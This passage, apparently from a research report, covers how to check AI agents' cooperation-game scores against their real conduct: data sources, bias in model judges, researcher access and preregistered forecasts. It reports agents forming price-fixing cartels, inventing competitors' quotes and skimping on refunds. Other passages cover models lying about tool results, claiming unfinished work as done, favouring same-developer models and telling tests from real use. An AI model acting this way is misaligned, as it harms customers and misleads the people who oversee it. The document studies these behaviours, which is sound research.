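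In Project Deal, items sold by Opus agents to Haiku agents went for $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect that Anthropic estimated for having Opus as the buyer. That estimate comes from comparing sales of the same items, but the two averages cover different items, so the gap between them may not be a pairing effect.

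A test can control which partners each agent faces. TERMS-Bench uses the same simulated counterparts for every agent. The Concordia contest put each agent in some groups made up mostly of its own copies and in others made up mostly of other agents. On a real marketplace, the best substitute is to assign partners at random for some of the orders. Otherwise, researchers have to adjust for partners afterwards, and they can only adjust for differences they recorded.

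### Who decides what happened

Software can check whether a payment arrived or an agent made a promised tool call. It takes judgment to decide whether a message was a promise, whether a cancellation had a good reason, or whether an agent lied. When there are thousands of conversations, researchers usually give this work to a language model and check a sample by hand.

The usual measure of agreement between judge and human is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when violations are rare. If agents keep 95% of their agreements, a judge that always answers "kept" is right 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

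An automated judge can agree with human annotators more on some questions than on others, so a researcher should report agreement for each label separately. In the study by Wei and colleagues, software recorded whether the agent carried out its promise, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged only the agent's messages to the person it had made the promise to. The model's kappa with a human annotator was 0.94 on whether a message asked if the promise still stood, but 0.64 on whether a message reported dropping the promise and explained why. Tang and colleagues compared their automated labels with 400 human ones and found a kappa of 0.70 for the overall outcome. Their system flagged too many responses, which would inflate violation rates.

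GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the tested models in both studies. Tang and colleagues reported its results separately because it had judged its own replies. They argued that any bias toward models from its own developer would affect the four open models equally, since those came from other developers. This argument supports comparisons among the four, but not between them and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Suppose two agents each break 10% of their agreements. A judge from the first agent's model family misses 40% of that agent's breaches and 10% of the other's, so the recorded violation rates will be 6% and 9%. If the first agent also scored higher in the games, the score will appear to predict a difference in conduct, when the difference comes from the judge's errors. Hiding the agents' names and scores helps, but a judge may still favor a familiar style. A safer design uses a judge from an unrelated family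 and has people check a random sample of conversations from each family of agents, including some in which the judge found nothing wrong. Adding AI judges helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes.

Judges also need the full record. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend giving judges the agent's complete instructions and testing the labeling rules on examples that weren't used to develop them. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer service benchmark. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

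Human labels also have limitations. Participants in Project Deal gave nearly identical fairness ratings to deals made by either model, even though the prices differed. Researchers should calculate who gained from prices and price limits, and use ratings to learn whether people were content.

### When outsiders pay

Two agents can cooperate well at other people's expense. Suppose two sellers whose goods cost them $1 each compete at a price of $2 and sell 100 units in total. They then agree to charge $3 and sell 60, which raises their joint profit from $100 to $120. The 60 remaining customers pay an extra $60 in total, and the 40 who no longer buy lose about $20 of benefit if their valuations were spread evenly between $2 and $3. Customers therefore lose about $80 overall. A study that logged only the sellers' dealings would record a kept agreement and a higher joint profit but miss the customers'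 loss.

Software can raise prices without an explicit agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs repeatedly arrived at prices above the competitive level. The programs did not communicate (*Institutional AI*, 2026), so a search for messages between them would not have revealed the collusion. To detect such collusion, researchers need the prices customers paid and an estimate of what they would have paid under competition.

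Language models have also fixed prices openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines. In an earlier round, reported by Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. In a later round, according to Vending Times, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

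Opus 5 was the worst of the three at keeping commitments. But a broken price-fixing agreement may leave customers better off, and a model that refused to join any cartel would have had no truces to break. The broken truces also don't show that Opus 5 cared about customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers very little in refunds.

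A standard public goods game can't distinguish an agent that helps everyone from one that helps only its partners, because nobody outside the group can lose. High scores might therefore predict both kept agreements and price-fixing. The two outcomes could cancel out in a combined index, and the result would depend on the choice of weights. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) lists bad weighting among the classic faults of an outcome measure and generally recommends using several outcomes rather than one. A study of agents that set prices should report harm to customers separately and exclude price-fixing agreements from the commitments it counts as worth keeping.

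## Where can records of agent-to-agent interaction be found, and who can use them?

To measure outcomes such as broken agreements, researchers need records of what deployed agents did. Millions of agent records are public, but most either don't identify the models or involve agents that work for the same person. Companies probably hold the records that would best suit a validation study.

### What a usable record contains

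Suppose a marketplace's log contains the line "14 May, buyer 31 cancelled order 5512." A researcher can't tell from this whether the buyer's agent behaved badly. The table lists what else the record should contain, using invented entries as examples.

| Field | Possible entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version on each side | The buyer's owner changed models on 10 May | The game score may belong to the old version |
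| Instructions | "Cancel whenever a cheaper offer appears" | The owner made the choice, not the agent |
| Options available | The agent could have asked for a lower price | An agent without alternatives didn't choose to defect |
| Messages | The seller wrote that cancelling was fine | A release is not a breach |
| Actions | The agent cancelled after the seller had shipped | Late cancellations do more damage |
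| Outcome | The seller lost $40 | Some breaches cost nothing |
| Dates | The cheaper offer arrived on 13 May | The order of events shows whether the agent had a reason to cancel |

Researchers can also use the model version and instructions to rebuild the agent system and have it play the cooperation games, if the developer still offers the model.

The options available to an agent are easy to overlook, because software usually logs only what happened. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand marketplace, is a good example to follow. Its log stores the inputs and result of every call an agent makes to the platform, including calls the platform blocked, so a blocked attempt to cancel would be visible.

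Researchers can't later add fields that are missing from a log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that detailed logs of single agents may still omit interactions between agents. Logs also tend to describe what agents did more fully than what they were allowed to do.

### Moltbook

The largest public source is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Meta bought it in March (Fortune, 2026). People set up the agents, many of which run on OpenClaw, a free program that operates an agent from its owner's computer.

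An open archive of the site covers 78 days, from 27 January to 14 April 2026. It holds 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments, with 175,886 accounts posting. The dataset in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) runs to 31 July and holds 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments from 183,565 accounts.

The open archive lacks most of the comments posted during the period it covers. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) had already collected 6.7 million comments by 9 March for *Form Without Function*, and they have published their collection. A researcher who used the archive to study which agents answer questions could wrongly conclude that an agent had not replied when its reply was missing from the archive.

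More seriously, outsiders don't know which models the accounts use. Di Ciocco and colleagues say that the prompts, memory and tools are generally unknown as well. A researcher therefore can't rebuild an agent to test it in a game, or tell when its owner has switched models.

Moltbook's instructions to agents are easier to recover. OpenClaw agents regularly download a checklist from the site and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 stored copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes in 40 days. New hard limits, such as a cap on the number of posts, changed behavior immediately. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. A difference between an agent's conduct in February and in March may therefore come from a change to the checklist.

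There is also little interaction to study. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, when 93.5% of comments received no reply. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages, and seven templates, some advertising cryptocurrencies, accounted for 16.1%. Over the longer period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. One-way exchanges still dominated in the data to July, and only 45,507 of the 183,565 accounts had ever written a comment.

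Moltbook might support a study of spamming or answering questions. It is a poor source of data on broken agreements because it has no orders or deliveries that would show whether an agent did what it promised.

### Did a person or an agent decide to post?

Owners can tell their agents what to post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify the accounts that people steer by looking at the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent that acts alone should post at fairly even intervals, while people intervene at irregular times. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation:

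coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.18, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours has a coefficient of about 1.44. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people.

The data covered 55,932 accounts over 14 days, but only 9,838 had the five posts that the method requires. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and placed the other 29.9% in between. A researcher who kept only the autonomous group would have about 1,500 accounts, less than 3% of the total.

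Li's main check uses an outage of about 44 hours that followed a security breach on Moltbook. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that accounts with irregular timing have attentive owners.

But the outage alone could create this pattern. Suppose an agent's posts are separated by ten gaps of exactly four hours and one 48-hour gap from the outage. Its coefficient is about 1.6, so the method would classify a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. The check is convincing only if the calculation excludes the outage.

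Li also compared timing with two other signals that should be related to human influence, promotional language and features of the owners' Twitter accounts, and found no association with either. Li concludes that these signals capture different aspects of human involvement, but the same result would appear if timing were a poor measure of it.

An owner's standing instructions are part of the agent system and don't undermine a validation study if the record includes them. Live intervention by the owner does, because the study would then be using a model's game score to predict a person's choices. Timing can't fully separate the two, since an owner can also write a promotional post and schedule it.

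### Coding agents

Programmers' records are much richer. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The sessions date from May 2025 to September 2026. The logs contain the developer's request, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its result. They include failed sessions and link each session to the proposed code change, so a researcher can see whether the project accepted it.

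The model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions, and separate instruction files are often missing too. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs, so it is hard to compare products. Comparing models is easier, because Copilot runs both Claude and GPT models in much the same harness.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had installed a logging tool. The sessions come from more than 700 projects and mainly from eight agents. The logs include transcripts of subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job) where the agent supports it. In 48% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent delegated at least one task to a subagent.

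Exchanges between a main agent and its helper agents are real interactions, but both sides work for the same developer and have little to gain from cheating each other. Records of these exchanges could still help validate a measure of honest disclosure, for example by letting researchers check whether a helper whose tests failed reports the failure to the main agent. The results might not carry over to dealings between agents of competing firms.

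Public code projects may also contain interactions between agents with different principals. If a contributor's agent proposes a change, and the project's agent asks for corrections, a researcher could check whether the contributor's agent makes the corrections it promises. AgentLogs is a reasonable place to look for such cases, although they may be rare.

### Company summaries and research games

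Companies have far more data than these public collections contain, but they usually publish only totals and averages. Richards and colleagues describe a Microsoft study that covered 13.5 million Copilot conversations but released no logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and reported figures such as the share of actions that appeared irreversible (0.8%).

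Such a figure can't validate a game score, because validation requires a separate outcome for each agent system. Anthropic itself can't easily produce those outcomes from this traffic. It has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session, and it can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered was real or simulated.

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) published logs of 999 research games among 49 models. In each game, seven agents talk in private, vote one another out, and choose a winner. The logs include each model's name, the private messages, the votes, and the reasons given for them.

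A record must identify the models on both sides because models may favor others from the same developer. Murphy found that, in the final vote, models from a finalist's own developer were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support it than models from other developers were (95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 11.8 points). Researchers could not detect such favoritism from a marketplace record that named only the buyer's model.

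A correlation between a public goods score and behavior in Agent Island would only link behavior in two games. Murphy warns that behavior in this low-stakes setting may not generalize to higher stakes. Agent Island's logs are more useful for testing a study's software and labeling rules before researchers get access to deployment data.

Most other open datasets have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues list 18 and describe only SWE-chat as coming from real-world use. Three of the 18 focus on multi-agent systems, and all three were built to study failures.

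### Payments, purchases and messages

Agents that buy things leave payment records. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) names four competing payment protocols for agents and reports that x402 has by far the most traffic. Programs use x402 to pay for web services, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The payments appear on blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can read.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyzed 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on the Base blockchain over 280 days to June 2026. In 21.2% of the payments, the money returned to the same wallet or moved around a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The remaining 15% may be independent trade or involve links that the researchers couldn't detect. They could establish only that independent payments were worth between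 about $188,000 and $20.3 million.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million payments on Base in a more recent 30-day period, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. The average payment was about five cents.

The ledger gives the date, the amount and both wallets, but not who controls each wallet. The request that led to the payment is stored elsewhere. A payment looks the same whether or not the buyer received anything in return, so these records can't show whether the seller kept its side of the deal.

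ERC-8004, a public registry, is meant to provide the missing identities and reputations. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered agents in August 2026. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most entries were placeholders. On the three blockchains studied, 3%, 4% and 15% of entries had a valid description with at least one working service.

The registry's ratings are no better as outcome measures. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fake accounts. Proof of payment is optional, so few ratings are linked to a verifiable transaction. Owners can also transfer entries, so one identifier may cover agents with different principals.

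Other protocols govern how agents communicate and place orders. A2A, which Google developed, lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange messages. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists traceability among A2A's example extensions, so a company can use A2A without it. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes three purchasing protocols that standardize the steps of an order. A common format would make logs easier to combine but wouldn't make them public.

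There appears to be no open collection of A2A messages or purchasing agents' negotiations from real deployments. The detailed records in *BazaarBench* and *Agentic Commerce World* come from simulations. The table compares the main public sources with the requirements for a usable record.

| Source | Models | Instructions and options | Outcome | Separate principals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Unknown | Site's instructions only | Replies and votes | Often, but one person may run many accounts |
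| AgentLogs | Known for 75% of sessions | Request, but often not the project's instructions | Whether the project accepted the code | Rarely |
| SWE-chat | Agent product known | User's prompts | How much code the user kept | No |
| Agent Island | Known | Rules of the game | Votes and winner | No, only assigned players |
| x402 ledger | Unknown | None | Payment, but not delivery | Often impossible to tell |

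### Why the best records are closed

No single company is likely to hold a complete record of a deal between two firms' agents. A model's developer may see its own model's instructions and the messages from the other side, but not the other agent's model or prompt. The marketplace has the messages, orders and payments from both sides, but may not have either agent's instructions. Project Deal avoided this problem because Anthropic ran the agents on both sides.

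To combine two firms' records of the same deal, researchers need an identifier that appears in both. One firm may store a purchase as order 5512 and the other as invoice 88. Matching them by time and amount fails when an agent places several identical orders within a minute. To avoid this problem, the agents could exchange a random deal number in their first message, and both firms could save it.

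The owners of both agents also have to agree to share their data, because each owner's log contains the other's messages. If 30% of owners are willing and they are paired at random, both sides will be willing in only 9% of deals. These deals are unlikely to be typical, because an owner whose agent often breaks agreements has a reason to refuse.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, because firms want to hide the price limits that researchers need to work out who gained from a deal. Contracts with customers or model developers may forbid sharing even when the firm is willing.

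Logs also contain private information in unexpected places. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents had posted access keys on Moltbook, where anyone could read them. Removing all text protects people but can make the data useless for studying promises. TraceLab, another collection of coding sessions, was released without the prompts, tool inputs or agents' output. A safer compromise is to label the conversations and release only the labels, model versions and dates, but outsiders can't check those labels against the text.

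### Ways to get access

The fullest access comes from working inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish its own risk assessments. According to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

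The arrangement is for assessing risk, but researchers could use the same model to study cooperation. They would need clear terms for customer data, which would include records of deals between customers' agents. The arrangement limits independence because the company chooses whom to admit and nobody outside can repeat the analysis. The right to criticize removals helps, since readers at least learn that something is missing.

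*Aggregate queries* let outsiders study conversations without reading them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied roughly 250,000 conversations this way. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other control over the findings.

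Nobody could read the conversations, so badly worded questions were hard to detect. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive.

Errors of this kind matter most for rare events. Suppose agents break 1% of their agreements, and the model that labels the conversations catches 90% of the breaches but also flags 2% of the kept agreements. The reported breach rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged agreements will actually have been kept. Outsiders can't discover this unless the company publishes the labeling model's error rates along with the percentage.

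A validation study would also need separate results for each agent system, because percentages for all conversations together can't show whether high-scoring agents behave better. The company would have to calculate each system's violation rate, attach its game scores, and release one anonymous row per system. Those rows could still identify a large customer, so the company might insist on running the final analysis itself. The researchers would then depend on the company for the data, the labels and the calculation.

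*Donated logs* give researchers much more freedom, because they can read the conversations, correct the labels and let others repeat the work. But the donors and the sessions they share may not be representative. SWE-chat covers early adopters who chose to share their sessions, and Richards and colleagues argue that it favors successful sessions because developers have to save their logs along with their code. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could inflate the average success rating, which is 73.2 out of 100 in their data. If 20% of all sessions had ended in failure without being saved, the true average would be 58.6.

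Researchers could ask firms that already trade with one another to donate all records of dealings between their agents from an agreed period. Automatic logging would prevent the firms from leaving out bad weeks. The firms could still behave better because they know researchers are watching, and those that join would probably be more trustworthy than average.

With *regulated access*, a public authority rather than the company would decide which researchers may see the data. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides for this at very large online platforms and search engines, but it would not cover most private deals between companies' agents. Where no law applies, companies set the terms. Meta, for example, offers research tools to approved applicants under a contract that it can change. The version saved in March 2026 listed three tools, none of them for Moltbook, and gave Meta sole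 discretion to add more.

A legal right of access would make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill, but a regulator could still restrict which questions they study and what they publish. The law would also have to require firms to record model versions and instructions, since access to incomplete logs would not help much.

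## Why should predictions be fixed before the outcomes are seen?

Researchers with access to suitable records can compare many game scores with many outcomes and report the pair that fits best. They can rule this out by preregistering the study, that is, publishing a dated record of their hypotheses, predictions and analyses before they see the outcomes. The best existing example to follow is an OpenAI study that forecast misbehavior in chat. It did not cover cooperation, but a study of cooperation scores could copy most of its design.

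### Four designs

Suppose researchers want to know whether contributions in a public goods game predict how often purchasing agents cancel orders between April and June. They could do the study in four ways.

| Design | What the researchers do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | In July, they score the agents and compare the scores with cancellations they can already see | They can choose the games, outcomes and agents that fit |
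| Concurrent | They score the agents in May while recording May's cancellations | Events in the market may have shaped the scores |
| Outcome-blinded | In July, they register forecasts before opening the records | They may have heard about the outcomes elsewhere |
| Fully prospective | In March, they register forecasts for April to June | Agents may change or disappear before the end of June |

A concurrent correlation can arise because the outcome affected the score. For example, an agent that remembers losing money to unreliable sellers in early May may contribute less in a game later that month, so its low score would be a result of its losses in the market.

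Outcome-blinding, which hides existing outcomes from researchers until they fix their predictions, saves months of waiting, but readers have to trust that nobody looked. If researchers wait for new outcomes instead, the agents may have left the market by July, and then nobody can score them.

A fully prospective study gives the strongest evidence if the researchers also fix the analysis in advance. If they score the agents in March but choose the outcome in July, they have nearly as much freedom as in a retrospective study. Retrospective studies are an inexpensive way to decide which games are worth testing prospectively.

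### What hindsight makes possible

Suppose 20 agent systems each have eight game scores and six recorded outcomes, and all 14 measures are unrelated to one another. The highest of the 48 correlations between a score and an outcome will still be about 0.5 on average. That is higher than the correlation of 0.42 that Sackett and colleagues estimated between structured job interviews and job performance.

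The scoring formula involves further choices. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) examined a competition in which teams improved AI agents for industrial maintenance. They recalculated the ranking under 80 versions of the formula, which differed in the weights of the two tracks and the scale of one minor component. The official winner came first in only 44% of the versions.

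*Withdrawn agents* can create a correlation that is absent from the full sample. Suppose 20 agent systems have high game scores and 20 have low ones. In each group, four systems break 30% of their agreements and sixteen break 2%, so both groups average 7.6% and the score doesn't predict how often agents break agreements. If the owners of the high scorers monitor them closely and withdraw the four bad ones, the remaining high scorers average 2% while the low scorers still average 7.6%. A researcher who analyzes only the agents still running in June will conclude that the score is predictive. Withdrawals can also hide a real relation, if owners withdraw the low scorers that behave badly.

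Many teams can drop out. In the maintenance competition, 149 teams registered, but only 11 had valid results in both tracks and received a final rank. Six of those 11 were teams of industry professionals, who made up 27.8% of the people registered.

Published games can confound a study that covers models from several years. Newer models may score higher because developers trained them on those games, and they may also behave better in deployment for unrelated reasons. The score would then correlate with good conduct across generations, even if it did not predict differences in conduct among current models.

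Researchers can avoid this by writing the games after training ends. OpenAI took a similar approach after its model GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. It suspected that the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from more recently disclosed security flaws. Researchers who want to preregister games without publishing them can register a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. When they release the games, anyone can recompute the code to check that the games haven't changed.

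### Forecasting misbehavior in ChatGPT

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI, their employer, could forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
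2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, label the replies for each known kind. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as lying about the results of tools or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. None covers how an agent treats other agents. The data also exclude traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from developers who build products on OpenAI's models, where companies' purchasing agents would appear.

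For the release of GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than a *previous-rate baseline*, which assumes that each kind of misbehavior will be as common as it was with the previous model.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test built from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This comparison covers nine categories.
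- No new type of misaligned behavior would occur in about 0.003% or more of replies.

The team scored the forecasts for the first two hypotheses by how surprising they made the actual results:

loss = −[(k ÷ n) × ln p + (1 − k ÷ n) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, n is the number of replies checked after release, and k is the number that showed the misbehavior. Suppose agents break 20 of 1,000 agreements. A forecast of 2% has a loss of 0.0980, compared with 0.1020 for a forecast of 1% and 0.1044 for 4%. The loss is lowest when the forecast equals the observed rate, so forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate or play down a risk.

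A forecast of exactly zero would have an infinite loss if even one violation occurred. To prevent this, the team added half a violation to each count and one reply to each total. With no violations in 1,000 simulated replies, the forecast would therefore be about 0.05%.

### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline overall (p = 0.66). It had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher average loss. The table shows some of the largest differences, in cases per 100,000 replies.

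| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |

The simulation predicted the new rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though the rate more than tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Calculator hacking was 21 times more common than the simulation predicted. Forecasting no change in its rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

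The average loss depends mostly on common kinds of misbehavior. The simulation's losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its gain on lying about tools, and most of the other categories hardly affected the result. Researchers who care most about rare but serious breaches of agreements would need to register a different weighting.

The simulation was much better at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the comparable categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right for 92% (12 of 13), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, it was right for 84%.

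This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The 13 cases come from three releases, and only the four for GPT-5.4 were blinded. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model produced extremist content on that test and so the test predicted no change. Nobody can know before a release which rates will change by 1.5 times, and choosing the categories that changed most puts the previous-rate baseline at a disadvantage, because it always predicts no change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, nevertheless emphasizes the simulation's advantage over both baselines in these categories.

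OpenAI also reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when the true number is 10. Over 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation could reflect that some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, which is also clear from the previous rates.

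A cooperation study also needs a previous-rate baseline. For an established purchasing agent, this would be its own cancellation rate in the preceding months, and for a new version it would be the rate of the version it replaces. For an agent with no history, it could be the average rate of all agents on the marketplace. Suppose the old version cancelled 4% of orders, the game score leads to a forecast of 6% for the new one, and the actual rate is 5%. The game-based forecast is off by a factor of 1.2 and the baseline by 1.25, so the games have barely improved the forecast.

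### Three versions of one result

Williams and colleagues first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The April forecasts were therefore blinded to the outcomes but not fully prospective. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in the baselines.

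| Version | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blinded | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only fully prospective forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline. The strongest result, p = 0.006, was partly due to an error that made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak. The corrected p-value is still below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the team says the result shouldn't count as confirmation because the correction came after they had seen the outcomes.

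A search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehavior, so the third hypothesis was not refuted. This conclusion assumes that the search would catch any type that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for this is one retrospective case, in which the same kind of search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

### Was the simulation wrong, or had the traffic changed?

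Forecasts can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment.

Suppose GPT-5.4 shows some misbehavior in 8 of every 100,000 real replies. If the rate is 4 per 100,000 when it answers the same users' messages again in a simulation, the simulated environment has halved the rate. If the rate is 6 per 100,000 when it answers messages from GPT-5.2's users in the simulation, the different traffic has raised the simulated rate by a factor of 1.5. The forecast of 6 is then too low by a factor of only 1.33, because the two errors partly cancel.

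The environment caused most of the largest misses. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, reduces the problem by simulating both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor and reporting the predicted change between them. Any distortion that affects both models equally cancels out. Researchers could use games in the same way to predict whether a new version will break more agreements than the old one, even if they can't predict the exact rate.

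Simulating an agent that uses tools is harder, because its actions change files, accounts and orders. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues gave another model the original code and records of past tool responses, and had it invent the tools' responses. When a third model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A simulated negotiation would also need a realistic partner. The chat study generated only one reply per conversation, so its method would not show whether an agent retaliates three messages later.

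### A version for outsiders

People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with the public WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of them. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons.

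Outsiders also can't read the models' full reasoning, which the labeling model used to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

An outsider could therefore make useful forecasts from old public data, but checking them still required OpenAI's real rates. No comparable collection of agents' negotiations seems to be public, so outsiders studying cooperation could register forecasts based on games and have a marketplace calculate the outcomes.

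### What a preregistration must freeze

A registration for a cooperation study should fix at least the following:

- *The agent systems.* List each model version, prompt, set of tools and memory setting. State what happens if an owner changes or withdraws one, for example that its record counts up to that day.
- *The games.* Include every wording and payoff, the number of games, and the formula for the score.
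- *The outcome.* Define it, give its start and end dates, and save the labeling instructions and the exact version of the model that applies them. Williams and colleagues used a window from 7 to 21 days after release.
- *The forecasts.* Give a number for every agent system, and save the code that produced it.
- *The baselines.* Register these as numbers too. One of the errors in the OpenAI study was a baseline rate entered as 74 per 100,000 when it should have been 267.7.
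- *The scoring.* Specify the loss, the statistical test and the result that would count as failure.
- *Access.* Say who can see the outcomes, and from what date.

Saving the simulation software matters as much as saving the forecasts. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation so much that the new measurements were no longer comparable with them. If the team had kept a working copy of the old simulation, it could have run both versions.

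Researchers can also test the whole analysis on invented data before registering it. This might have caught a mistake in the maintenance competition, where one component was supposed to count for 10% of the score. The organizers measured it from 0 to 1 and the other components from 0 to 100, so it never contributed more than 0.05 points. If all the components had been on the same scale, the top two teams would have swapped places.

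Researchers can still make changes after registering their predictions. If they find a better method halfway through, they can add new dated forecasts and later score them alongside the originals, as Williams and colleagues did.

### Can a model tell that a game is a test?

Tilli warned that an agent that recognizes a game as a test may behave differently in it than in real work. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from production. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated deployment. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions.

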